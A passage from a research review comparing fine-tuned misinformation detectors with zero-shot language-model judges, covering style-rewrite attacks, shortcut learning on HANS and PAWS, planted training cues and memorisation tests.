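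*MANTIS* also reports the share of originally correct verdicts that at least one of the three changes overturned. On PolitiFact, this was 15% to 19% for the trained detectors and 21% to 46% for the judges. On GossipCop, it was 9.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 17.8% for BERT. The judge's lower rate does not necessarily mean it is more robust, since its accuracy on the original articles was only 60%. A judge that calls nearly every article real will also have a low rate, because it will keep doing so after a rewrite.

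The Chinese results, based on rewrites by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, include a clearer case of a judge following the cue. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 1,350 balanced items fell from 67.0% to 36.0% when the framing changed.

### False passages and small errors

Two benchmarks from 2025 examine other effects of surface form. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built MisBench from facts in Wikidata, an open database. They replaced the correct answer in each fact with a false one of the same type, then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 write passages supporting the false version and rewrite them in six styles, including an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a blog.

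To test the effect of style, the researchers selected questions that a language model could answer correctly from memory, then showed it a false passage and asked again. Passages written like encyclopedia entries or scientific references misled the models most on claims about a single fact. News reports and confident language were more misleading on claims that combine two facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director.

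Peng and colleagues explain the first result by noting that the formal passages share more wording with the question and are easier for a language model to predict. But the formal passages had the same two properties in the second case, where they were less misleading, so something else must contribute, perhaps the way the models combine facts.

MisBench also tests whether models can identify misinformation when prompted directly. GPT-4o detected 88% to 99% of the false passages, depending on the kind of error and on whether the model had stored the fact. Llama 3 8B detected 9% to 50%. Stored knowledge improved detection, as with Qwen2.5-72B, which detected 57% of passages with a simple factual error when it had stored the fact and 44% when it hadn't.

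However, this score counts only false passages, so a model that always answered "misinformation" would get 100%. The small Qwen2.5-3B recognised 73% of the simple factual errors it had the knowledge to spot, while Qwen2.5-7B recognised 14%. This could be because the smaller model answers "misinformation" more readily. MisBench shows that style affects language models, but it can't show which kind of detector is more robust because it includes no trained detector.

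Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, compare fine-tuned detectors with zero-shot language model judges. They gave each model a FEVER claim with evidence from Wikipedia and asked whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They then changed the claims in 16 small ways, such as adding typing errors, substituting synonyms and replacing letters with symbols. These changes are unrelated to the label, so the test measures sensitivity to noise rather than reliance on a shortcut.

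| Accuracy | BERT, fine-tuned | Mistral, zero-shot | Llama 3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 94.0% | 72.7% | 57.4% |
| Typing errors | 75.0% | 67.0% | 44.2% |
| Contractions written in full | 81.8% | 70.4% | 47.3% |
| Contractions introduced | 81.4% | 70.3% | 47.6% |
| Adjectives replaced by synonyms | 81.4% | 69.7% | 46.8% |

Mistral and a third judge, Gemma, lost much less accuracy than BERT in each of these tests, but BERT remained the most accurate model. Llama 3 lost about as much accuracy as BERT. It was the only judge without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

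The losses in the last three rows may overstate BERT's sensitivity to small wording changes. Writing out contractions can affect only claims that contain them, and replacing adjectives can affect only claims with adjectives, so such different changes are unlikely to each lower BERT's score by between 12 and 13 points. The altered test sets may share some other difference from the original, such as formatting, that contributes to the losses.

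Mamta and Cocarascu also grouped the claims by sentiment without rewriting them. Mistral was right about 76% of the positive claims and 66% of the negative ones. Because the two groups contain different claims, the negative ones may just be harder.

### Model generation, prompt and starting score

The judges in the study by Wu and colleagues are now several generations old, but the problem persists in newer models. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral fell below chance on the same articles, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's performance dropped sharply in *MANTIS*. Evidence on the strongest commercial models is more limited.

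*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on real GossipCop articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly rejected entertainment news 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news (politics, crime and other public affairs), and GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. The other two models showed no comparable gap.

Rewriting the entertainment articles in a hard-news style had small and inconsistent effects, so Lai concludes that style alone doesn't explain the gap. This fits the results for Llama 3.1, which rejected about 20% of the real GossipCop articles in both their original and neutral versions. In the other studies, sensational real articles and soberly written fakes hurt performance. Lai's style test included neither, so it doesn't show whether these four models would accept a well-disguised fake.

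Accuracy can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.7% on the original PolitiFact articles in *A Layer-wise Study*, where it chose between options A and B, and 66.7% in *MANTIS*, where it answered in one word. Lai halved DeepSeek-V3.2's false alarms on entertainment news by prompting it to act as an entertainment news fact-checker, but the same instruction hardly helped GPT-5.2. Accuracy estimates are also imprecise on a test set of 90 articles. In *A Layer-wise Study*, Llama 3's accuracy of 33% on one restyled version of PolitiFact has a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 44%.

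A low starting score limits a judge's losses when rewriting only removes useful information, because accuracy can then fall no further than about 50%. Accuracy can go much lower if the new style points to the wrong label and the judge follows it. GPT-3.5 began with a macro-F1 of 56% on GossipCop and still lost 17 points. The small losses that Wan and colleagues measured for judges close to chance may therefore be due as much to their averaging over both pairings as to the low starting scores.

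### Whether the facts survived the rewriting

All of these comparisons keep the original labels, which is fair only if the rewriting doesn't change the facts. As in the planted-cue tests, an invented detail can make a true story partly false. Adding "allegedly" to the sober version of a false story can make it less false, because it then claims less than the original did. Either change would lower a judge's score, just as a preference for sober text would.

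The attack by Wu and colleagues is the most exposed to this problem. Their instruction named a publisher's style but didn't ask GPT-3.5 to preserve the facts. They later used GPT-3.5 to check whether articles and their rewrites supported each other's main claims, and 86% to 89% of the pairs passed. But the same model had done the rewriting, and the check covered objective-sounding versions of articles, not the CNN and tabloid versions used in the attack. In one example they print, the rewrite adds "allegedly" to a statement about what some photographs showed and ends with a new paragraph expressing concern.

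Tahmasebi and colleagues told the model not to change any facts. An expert then compared 30 PolitiFact articles with their rewrites, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the model had altered quotations to fit the tone. The sentiment attack used negative versions of the real articles, so some of those articles were no longer entirely real. The result for neutral versions is reassuring, but the sample is small. If one in five neutral versions contained a changed fact, a sample of ten would still show none about 11% of the time.

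*MANTIS* used stricter instructions, which required the rewriting model to copy any quotations word for word and to add no facts, sources or certainty. Two annotators checked 60 pairs, half of them in English, and agreed after discussion that 58 had kept their factual claims. An error rate of about 3% is far too low to explain losses of around 20 points. Altered facts can therefore explain little of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's failures, though they may have contributed a good deal to the judges' failures in the study by Wu and colleagues.

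## Separating the effect of fine-tuning from that of model size

Most comparisons of trained detectors with zero-shot judges use a small fine-tuned model and a much larger prompted one. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested BERT, which has about 110 million weights, and LLaMA2-13B, which has about 13 billion. The two models were also pretrained on different texts. If one loses more accuracy than the other, the cause could be fine-tuning, size, pretraining or a combination.

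Let D be the accuracy that a model loses on a difficult test. The usual comparison measures

D(small, fine-tuned) − D(large, prompted)

which is the sum of two differences:

effect of fine-tuning: D(small, fine-tuned) − D(small, prompted)

effect of the model: D(small, prompted) − D(large, prompted)

Researchers can separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of model size by prompting the small model without fine-tuning it. They could instead fine-tune the large model, but the two methods would give different estimates if fine-tuning harms large models less than small ones.

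Researchers have run such experiments mostly on language tasks other than misinformation detection, and mostly between 2020 and 2022. The models are now several generations old and their scores are out of date, but the experimental designs separate the effects of fine-tuning and model size, which the misinformation tests mix together.

### HANS and PAWS

Many of these experiments use two challenge sets, HANS and PAWS, in which the shortcut is word overlap.

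HANS tests inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a common training set of 393,000 sentence pairs, the answer is usually "yes" when the sentences share most of their words. HANS contains 30,000 pairs with high overlap, and the answer is "yes" for only half of them. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". In other pairs, the second sentence copies an unbroken stretch of the first ("The managers near the scientist resigned" and "The scientist resigned") or a whole clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"). A model that relies on overlap answers "yes" every time and scores 50%.

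The Quora version of PAWS does the same with 677 pairs of questions from that website, where the task is to decide whether both ask the same thing. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same words but differ in meaning. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, report accuracies that imply about 28% of these pairs have the same meaning. A model that relies on word overlap would therefore score about 28%, but one that always answered "different" would score about 72%.

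### One model before and after fine-tuning

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large with and without fine-tuning. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in hidden words, not to write answers, so they turned each sentence pair into a text with a gap, such as "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." To use the model as a zero-shot judge, they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" in the gap. They then fine-tuned it on 512 labelled examples of each answer, keeping the model size, pretraining, prompt and answer words the same.

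The table also includes a third pair of tests, SNLI and the Scramble Test. SNLI is another inference dataset, and the Scramble Test contains sentence pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". The last column shows results for fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the weights.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the penalty |
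|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 51.1% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| HANS (accuracy) | 62.6% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| Quora pairs (F1) | 35.4% | 82.1% | 81.5% |
| PAWS (F1) | 51.8% | 29.6% | 37.1% |
| SNLI (accuracy) | 49.7% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| Scramble Test (accuracy) | 64.7% | 50.1% | 55.4% |

Fine-tuning raised every ordinary score by more than 30 points and lowered every challenge score. The same happened with RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT, so the challenge score fell in all twelve comparisons. On the HANS pairs that rearrange the words, like the doctor and the actor, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large followed word overlap almost every time, scoring 100% when the answer was "yes" and below 10% when it was "no".

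This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone can create reliance on a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the model understood the sentences beforehand. On HANS, RoBERTa-large began only 12.6 points above guessing. The PAWS result is harder to interpret because the classes are unequal in size. If the F1 is an average over both classes, as the figures suggest, a model would score about 42% on PAWS by always answering "different" and about 22% by always answering "same". RoBERTa's fall from 51.8% to 29.6% would then be mostly a shift towards answering "same". Its starting score of 35.4% on ordinary Quora pairs suggests that it could barely tell the two classes apart before fine-tuning.

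### The penalty on moving weights

Utama and colleagues describe the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys something that a network had learned earlier. To counter it, they penalised any movement of the weights away from their pretrained values:

loss = α × L + (1 − α) × (λ / 2) × Σ (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here L is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, θ_i is a weight during fine-tuning and θ_i* is its value at the end of pretraining. With their setting of λ = 5,000, moving one weight by 0.01 adds 0.25 to the penalty, before the factor (1 − α). The value of α rises during training and passes one half after 60% of the steps. The penalty therefore keeps the weights close to their pretrained values at first, and the labels have more influence later.

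The penalty recovered about 70% of the loss on HANS and about a third of the loss on PAWS and the Scramble Test. It lowered scores on the ordinary tests by at most 1.6 points. Freezing the lowest 18 layers was less reliable, because it raised the scores on HANS to 61.6% and PAWS to 35.6% but lowered the Scramble Test score to 45.3%. It also lowered all three ordinary test scores.

These results fit the idea that fine-tuning overwrites useful knowledge, which is close to the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues studied. They fit equally well with the idea that a model has more trouble learning a shortcut when its weights can't move far. Utama and colleagues ran another test that helps distinguish these explanations. They fine-tuned one copy on 32 examples per answer and another on 512, with the same number of training steps, and the copy with fewer examples did better on HANS. If the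 updates alone were overwriting the old knowledge, the same number of steps should have done similar damage to both copies. They suggest that a larger sample contains more examples that support the shortcut, so the harm seems to come at least partly from what the model learns from the labels.

### More training data can reverse the loss

The fine-tuning sets in these experiments were very small. RoBERTa-large scored 62.6% on HANS with no fine-tuning and 54.8% after fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples, but it reached 77.1% when Tu and colleagues fine-tuned it on all 393,000 MNLI pairs for up to 20 passes through the data.

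The number of counterexamples probably explains much of this. Tu and colleagues counted 727 MNLI pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but the answer is not "yes". At that rate, a sample of 1,536 pairs would contain about three. Training on the full collection exposes the model to all 727, and repeated passes give it time to learn them. The two studies also fine-tuned the model differently, but this is unlikely to account for the higher score, because the model scored 52.6% on HANS when Utama and colleagues used the standard method with a new classifier head.

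A misinformation detector may never be trained on enough counterexamples to stop relying on a shortcut. In the ISOT corpus, for example, all the real articles come from Reuters, so adding more articles from the same publishers would supply few cases in which the publisher's style points to the wrong label.

### Question answering across datasets

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated over 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, on finding answers in a passage. Their reference dataset was SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. The other 15 datasets included questions about news reports, product reviews and medical papers.

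Models that do well on SQuAD usually do well elsewhere too, so comparing raw scores would mostly reward the best models. The researchers therefore fitted a trend to the fully fine-tuned models and measured each model's distance from it:

effective robustness = F1 on the other datasets − F1 that the trend predicts from the SQuAD score

Zero-shot models and models given examples only in the prompt were well above the trend. Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size was not strongly related to effective robustness. In GPT models with over a billion weights, effective robustness fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the same direction as in the experiments on HANS.

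However, smaller drops in score didn't mean better answers. The best fine-tuned model had about the same F1 on the other datasets as the best model with examples in its prompt, and it was more than ten points better on SQuAD. SQuAD is also unfamiliar to a zero-shot model, so a steady score across all 16 datasets is partly to be expected. The study measures transfer between datasets in general and doesn't identify any particular shortcut.

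Awadalla and colleagues also found that methods that freeze nearly all of the pretrained weights and train only a small set of weights are no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning. This matters for the overwriting explanation because it shows that leaving the original weights intact is not enough to keep the original behaviour. Wan and colleagues showed the same with their frozen-encoder detectors.

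### A misinformation judge that fine-tuning improved

In misinformation detection, the closest comparison suggests the opposite. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B on ordinary news articles and tested it under their CNN and tabloid style attack. They also trained a variant with restyled articles added to the training data. The table shows macro-F1 on the restyled test articles.

| LLaMA2-13B | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
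|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 33.2% | 25.8% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary articles | 37.0% | 47.8% | 34.3% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary and restyled articles | 44.4% | 56.1% | 42.2% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary articles raised the score by 22 points on GossipCop and by 2 to 4 points on the other two datasets. This suggests that fine-tuning does not always make a model more dependent on style, since greater dependence should have lowered these scores.

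The results probably differ from those of the HANS experiments because the models performed differently before fine-tuning. RoBERTa was above chance on HANS, whereas LLaMA2-13B was below chance on restyled GossipCop articles, so it already had a preference for the wrong label. Style may be only weakly linked to the label in GossipCop's celebrity news, and training on it could then have weakened that preference. The gain was under two points on LUN, whose training articles have very distinctive styles, although the model received almost as many weight updates as on GossipCop. On PolitiFact it had little opportunity to learn, because one pass through 360 articles in batches of 16 gives about 23 updates.

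The improved scores are still poor. On PolitiFact and LUN, the model fine-tuned on ordinary articles scored barely above the 33.3% that a program would get by giving every article the same verdict, and it was far behind fine-tuned RoBERTa on all three datasets. Wu and colleagues also report the fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B's scores only on restyled articles. Its scores on ordinary articles may have improved even more, in which case restyling would lower them by more than it did before fine-tuning. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can raise a judge's accuracy under a style attack, but not whether it makes the judge rely less on style.

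### Larger models and more pretraining text

Isolating the effect of the model requires keeping fine-tuning the same while changing the model. Tu and colleagues did this with BERT and RoBERTa, which share an architecture but were pretrained on about 16 and 160 gigabytes of text, respectively. They also fine-tuned a BERT with random starting weights. The challenge scores are accuracies after fine-tuning on the full MNLI and Quora datasets.

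| Model | Pretraining text | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | None | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, tripling the size of BERT added 9 points, and additional pretraining text added 12 points to the base model. On PAWS, neither change made much difference, and the best pretrained model was only 2 points ahead of one with no pretraining.

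Tu and colleagues attribute this contrast to the counterexamples. The Quora collection has only 247 pairs with identical words and different meanings, and the PAWS questions are longer and more complex than the HANS sentences (20.7 words on average, compared with 9.2). When trained directly on examples from each challenge set, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but needed nearly 12,000 examples to approach 90% on PAWS. Size and pretraining seem to help a model learn from a few exceptions to a shortcut, but the model still needs those exceptions.

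Bandel and colleagues measured the reliance itself. On a set of pairs with high overlap, they calculated

reliance = accuracy where overlap gives the right answer − accuracy where it gives the wrong one

TruthOverTricks reports averaged scores for zero-shot judges, which hide this kind of difference. The score is near zero for a model that ignores word overlap and 100 points for one that uses only overlap. The table gives scores on the HANS pairs that rearrange the words, after one and six passes through the training data.

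| Model | Passes | Overlap right | Overlap wrong | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 7.2 |

After one pass over the same training data, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large differed by only 1.9 points on ordinary MNLI test pairs, but by 71 points in reliance on overlap. The difference in reliance must come from the large model's size or from what that size had let it learn in pretraining.

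A model can have a low reliance figure and still perform poorly. BERT-base's reliance figure fell from 93.7 to 18.5, but its average accuracy on these pairs after six passes was about 53%, close to guessing. It had stopped using overlap but had not learned a much better way to classify the pairs.

The gains were again much smaller on PAWS. After six passes, RoBERTa-large had a reliance of 70.9 points, slightly more than the 68.2 of RoBERTa-base. The best model in the study, a large version of the encoder model ELECTRA, correctly classified 93.7% of the pairs with the same meaning and 42.0% of the others. Longer training and larger models removed most of one form of the overlap shortcut but left most of another, although both rely on counting shared words. It would be risky to assume that they remove reliance on tone or publisher style.

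Bandel and colleagues suspect that the advantage of large models comes from pretraining. As a rough check, they compared how well base and large versions predict ordinary and unusual sentences before fine-tuning. The large versions were 4% to 8% better on ordinary sentences and 15% to 33% better on unusual ones. A model that handles rare cases well might learn more from a few counterexamples, though the check doesn't test this directly.

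### GPT-3 against the fine-tuned encoders

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* compares BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the full collections, with GPT-3, which is hundreds of times larger. GPT-3 received 16 randomly chosen training examples in its prompt, so it was not a zero-shot judge.

| Accuracy | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2% | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| HANS | 71.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
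| Quora pairs | 91.3% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| PAWS | 40.1% | 39.5% | 73.7% |

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* presents its results on both challenge sets as evidence that GPT-3 is more robust, because GPT-3's scores dropped least. But RoBERTa was still more accurate on HANS. GPT-3 dropped only 2.3 points there because it started from a lower score on MNLI.

GPT-3 also used the overlap shortcut, as a breakdown of its HANS results shows. When overlap was misleading, it was right on 96.9% of pairs that rearrange the words, but on 53.7% of pairs that copy a stretch of the first sentence and 42.2% of pairs that copy a whole clause. When the correct answer was "yes", it scored at least 84% on each type. According to the paper, this reliance on overlap most likely comes from pretraining.

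The PAWS result is much more striking, since GPT-3 beat both encoders by over 30 points. But its score of 73.7% is close to the 72% that a model would get by always answering "different", assuming the same mix of pairs. GPT-3 evidently did not give that answer to every question pair, because it scored 83.5% on the ordinary ones. Still, accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the PAWS score came from correctly judging whether the questions in a pair meant the same thing and how much came from a bias towards "different". With only four examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 80.5%, which is harder to explain by such a bias.

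Size alone doesn't explain the result either. An earlier version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, also given 16 examples, scored 72.4% on ordinary Quora pairs and 42.4% on PAWS. Its PAWS score is about the same as BERT's, even though it has around 500 times as many weights and wasn't fine-tuned on Quora pairs. The two versions of GPT-3 were trained differently, so something in their training probably mattered more than the number of weights.

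The paper's clearest evidence for GPT-3 comes from contrast sets, in which experts slightly edit test examples so that the correct answer changes. A model that relies on the general wording of a text will miss many of these edits. On film reviews, BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2% and GPT-3 from 94.1% to 93.6%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, RoBERTa fell from 86.1% to 71.1% and GPT-3 from 85.5% to 80.0%. The models' original scores were nearly equal on both tasks, so a low starting score can't explain GPT-3's smaller drops. But GPT-3 was both trained differently and far larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training method from that of size.

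### Shortcuts from examples in the prompt

Labelled examples in a prompt may contain a false link between a cue and the label. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* tested this with gender stereotypes by asking GPT-3 whom a pronoun refers to. In the invented example "The mechanic called the receptionist because she had finished the repair", "she" is the mechanic, but the stereotype points to the receptionist. The researchers varied only the 16 examples in the prompt. The table covers the harder questions, which require knowledge of the world.

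| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy when the stereotype is right | Accuracy when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Half fit the stereotype | 89.2% | 81.1% |
| All fit the stereotype | 93.4% | 42.4% |
| All contradict the stereotype | 50.8% | 80.8% |

This is close to a planted-cue test without any training. When the stereotype matched the answer in all 16 examples, GPT-3 lost almost 39 points on questions where it didn't match. When the examples reversed the link, the losses moved to questions where the stereotype did match. A language model can therefore learn a shortcut from a handful of examples without any change to its weights, so overwriting can't explain the shortcut here.

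The same paper also tested GPT-3 on ambiguous questions, which describe two people and ask which of them did something when the text doesn't contain the answer. The correct response is that nobody can tell. Without examples, GPT-3 was right 60.5% of the time. After eight examples that each named the stereotyped person, its accuracy fell to 2.6% and its answers leaned strongly towards stereotypes. Eight examples that each named the *other* person had almost the same effect, with an accuracy of 2.5% and nearly as strong a leaning. GPT-3 had apparently learned from both prompts that it must name someone, and it then chose according to a preference from its pretraining. Adding examples can therefore expose an existing preference as well as create a new shortcut.

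Ordinary examples seem to do less harm. In Wu and colleagues' tests, including two labelled articles in the prompt slightly lowered GPT-3.5's scores on restyled articles, while including four slightly raised them. Two or four articles give little information about the link between style and label, and GPT-3.5 already did badly on restyled articles without them. Going from four examples to 16 raised GPT-3's accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs from 78.2% to 83.5% but lowered its accuracy on PAWS from 80.5% to 73.7%. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on RoBERTa, but different examples might have changed GPT-3's results.

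### Fine-tuning newer and larger models

In a more recent study of larger models, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights to answer questions about a passage, solve arithmetic problems and follow instructions. They planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data. The table shows accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, averaged over the three models.

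| Planted pattern | 10% of the data | 90% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Passage: the correct response is always "no answer" | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| Passage: the answer is never in the first 30% of the text | 43.9% | 32.0% |
| Passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% | 56.7% |
| Arithmetic: the result is always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% | 64.3% |

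Two patterns, questions with "no answer" and questions with late answers, did serious damage, while the other three did none. The models may still have learned the harmless patterns, because a model that has learned to put a date in every answer can still answer correctly, and the tests didn't reverse the link between the pattern and the right answer. A planted cue in a misinformation dataset is more dangerous because the detector has only two labels, and following the cue means giving up the correct one.

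Larger models were no more robust in the worst case. With "no answer" in 90% of the data, the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0%, and the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 44.2% to 12.2%. With late answers, the largest model lost about 11 points and the middle one about 12.

Shuieh and colleagues also used two methods that train a model to prefer good answers over bad ones. In the "no answer" test, models trained with one of these methods, direct preference optimization, lost only 2.5 points, though they started from 30.9%. Direct preference optimization made one pass through the data, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made three with a learning rate almost seven times as high. The smaller loss could therefore come from the shorter and slower training instead of the method itself.

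The study has no scores for the Llama models before this training, so it measures the effect of a worse training set, not of fine-tuning itself. But it does show that a model far larger than BERT can learn a misleading pattern from its training data and lose most of its accuracy as a result. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that learned a planted cue in restaurant reviews is a similar case. Both results are evidence against the idea that size alone would make a large language model resist shortcuts in a misinformation dataset.

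## What zero-shot judges base their verdicts on

A zero-shot judge's verdict must come from its earlier training and the text in the prompt. Wan and colleagues suggest that such judges respond more to a text's meaning than to its surface, but their planted-cue tests can't confirm this. Testing it directly requires checking whether the verdicts follow the facts.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a judge sees a true claim, "Eastmere council voted to keep the library open", and a false one, "Eastmere council voted to close the library". It then sees both claims again in an angry tone. If the judge works from the content, its verdict should change with the fact and stay the same when only the tone changes. Two figures capture this:

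fact sensitivity = share of true claims accepted − share of false claims accepted

wording sensitivity = share of verdicts that change when only the wording changes

| Invented judge | Fact sensitivity | Wording sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "real" | 0 points | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 0 points | 50% |
| Accepts calm texts and rejects angry ones | 0 points | 100% |
| Knows every fact and ignores tone | 100 points | 0% |

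Stable verdicts alone therefore prove little. Fact sensitivity, the difference between how often a judge accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones, is easy to calculate from published results. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, it is twice the number of percentage points by which accuracy exceeds 50%, so a judge with 56% accuracy accepts true claims only 12 points more often than false ones.

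A judge may have low fact sensitivity because it fails to process what the claim says, or because it processes the claim correctly but lacks the fact needed to check it. Supplying the fact in the prompt distinguishes these causes. Mistral did fairly well when Mamta and Cocarascu gave it evidence with each claim, so a much lower score without evidence would suggest that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

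### Claims with few surface cues

Wan and colleagues built two datasets, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, in which surface cues should be of little use. They made each one in four steps:

1. They took questions and correct answers from an existing question answering dataset (Natural Questions or StreamingQA), keeping only questions that begin with "when", "where", "what" or "who".
2. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for a false answer that was short and looked plausible.
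3. They used grammar rules to turn the question and each answer into a statement.
4. They had CoEdIT, a text-editing model, correct the grammar.

The question "When was the last time anyone was on the moon?" becomes "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972." The false version has the same form with a different answer. Because the same rules produce both, a detector can't rely on tone or publisher style. Some differences may remain, since Llama 3 wrote the false answers but not the true ones. A generated answer could also be true by accident, and no construction step checks for this.

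| Accuracy on the original claims | NQ-Misinfo | Streaming-Misinfo |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, zero-shot | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3, zero-shot | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| BERT | 58.5% | 54.5% |
| DeBERTa | 66.0% | 61.5% |
| CMTR | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| DisC | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| CATCH | 53.0% | 56.5% |

Each test set has 200 items, so a program that guesses would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests. Of the four judge scores, only Mistral's on NQ-Misinfo is above that range. The trained detectors also scored close to chance, even though the researchers reported the best of five runs for each. BERT scored 90.5% on the AntiVax tweets but 54.5% on Streaming-Misinfo. Wan and colleagues conclude that existing detectors can't identify misinformation when that requires factual knowledge.

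This result counts against their own explanation of why the judges were stable. If the judges had a much better grasp of factual content, they should have scored highest on these claims, which offer few other cues. Instead, DeBERTa, a much smaller model, scored highest on both datasets. Its lead may come from facts stored in its encoder or from some remaining difference between the human and the generated answers.

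The two judges' average accuracy was also stable on these claims, staying between 50.0% and 59.8% whichever cue the researchers added when rewriting them. That is a fact sensitivity of 0 to about 20 points, which is closer to that of the invented judge that flips a coin than to that of the one that knows every fact.

The test may be unusually hard for Llama 3, because a version of the same model chose the false answers for their plausibility. Larger models also know more, and GPT-4o caught far more of the false passages in MisBench than the small Llama 3 did. A large current model would therefore probably score higher on NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo than the two judges in the planted-cue tests did.

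### Stored facts and remembered verdicts

When a zero-shot judge rejects a false claim, it may be using relevant facts learned in pretraining or reproducing a verdict that appeared with the claim in its pretraining data. PolitiFact publishes each claim it checks with a rating and an explanation, and researchers post labelled datasets such as LIAR online. Pretraining data collected from the web could include any of these pages.

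A memorized verdict gives a model the correct answer on an old dataset but doesn't help with a new claim, while knowledge of the underlying fact also helps with new claims about the same matter. Neither helps with events after the model's pretraining data end, and language models often make up answers about those events. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models did this for 60.33% of questions, averaged across the models tested.

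Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, tried to separate detection from memorisation by giving 17 language models three tests.

- **New items.** The researchers wrote 100 real and 100 fake news items in the style of PolitiFact, with the fakes designed to fool language models.
- **Recent claims.** They collected posts from X every six hours for a week and had GPT-4o mini turn them into 157 claims. Each model received the claims with pages from a web search. The researchers labelled the claims several days later, once fact-checkers had published their findings.
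- **Renamed claims.** GPT-4o mini replaced the people and organisations in LIAR2, an extended version of LIAR, with invented ones and added a short description of each. A claim that Pfizer suppressed reports of side effects became a claim about "VaxGen", described as a pharmaceutical company.

The table gives results for some of the models. Xu and Yan report accuracy on renamed claims and how much it changed from the original claims, so readers can calculate the original accuracy.

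| Model | New items (F1) | Recent claims, with search | LIAR2, original names | LIAR2, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 71.8% | 87.8% | 33.9% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.2% | 80.3% | 35.3% | 33.2% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 60.8% | 72.1% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68.8% | 82.3% | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 74.3% | 30.9% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.5% | 61.0% | 41.0% | 31.2% |
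| Llama 3 8B | 32.8% | 55.3% | 32.4% | 30.6% |

The very low LIAR2 figures would make sense if the models were choosing among PolitiFact's six grades, where guessing gives about 17%. On the new items, ten of the 17 models had an F1 below 50%. Some of these items concern 2024, after the training data of many of the models ends. The prompt told the models to choose a label by reasoning if they didn't know the answer, so for such items they could judge only whether the story sounded likely.

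#### What the renaming test measures

Replacing the names changed accuracy by less than five points for 15 of the 17 models. Xu and Yan treat a drop in accuracy as a sign that a model relies on memorised names, and stable or higher accuracy as a sign that it generalises well.

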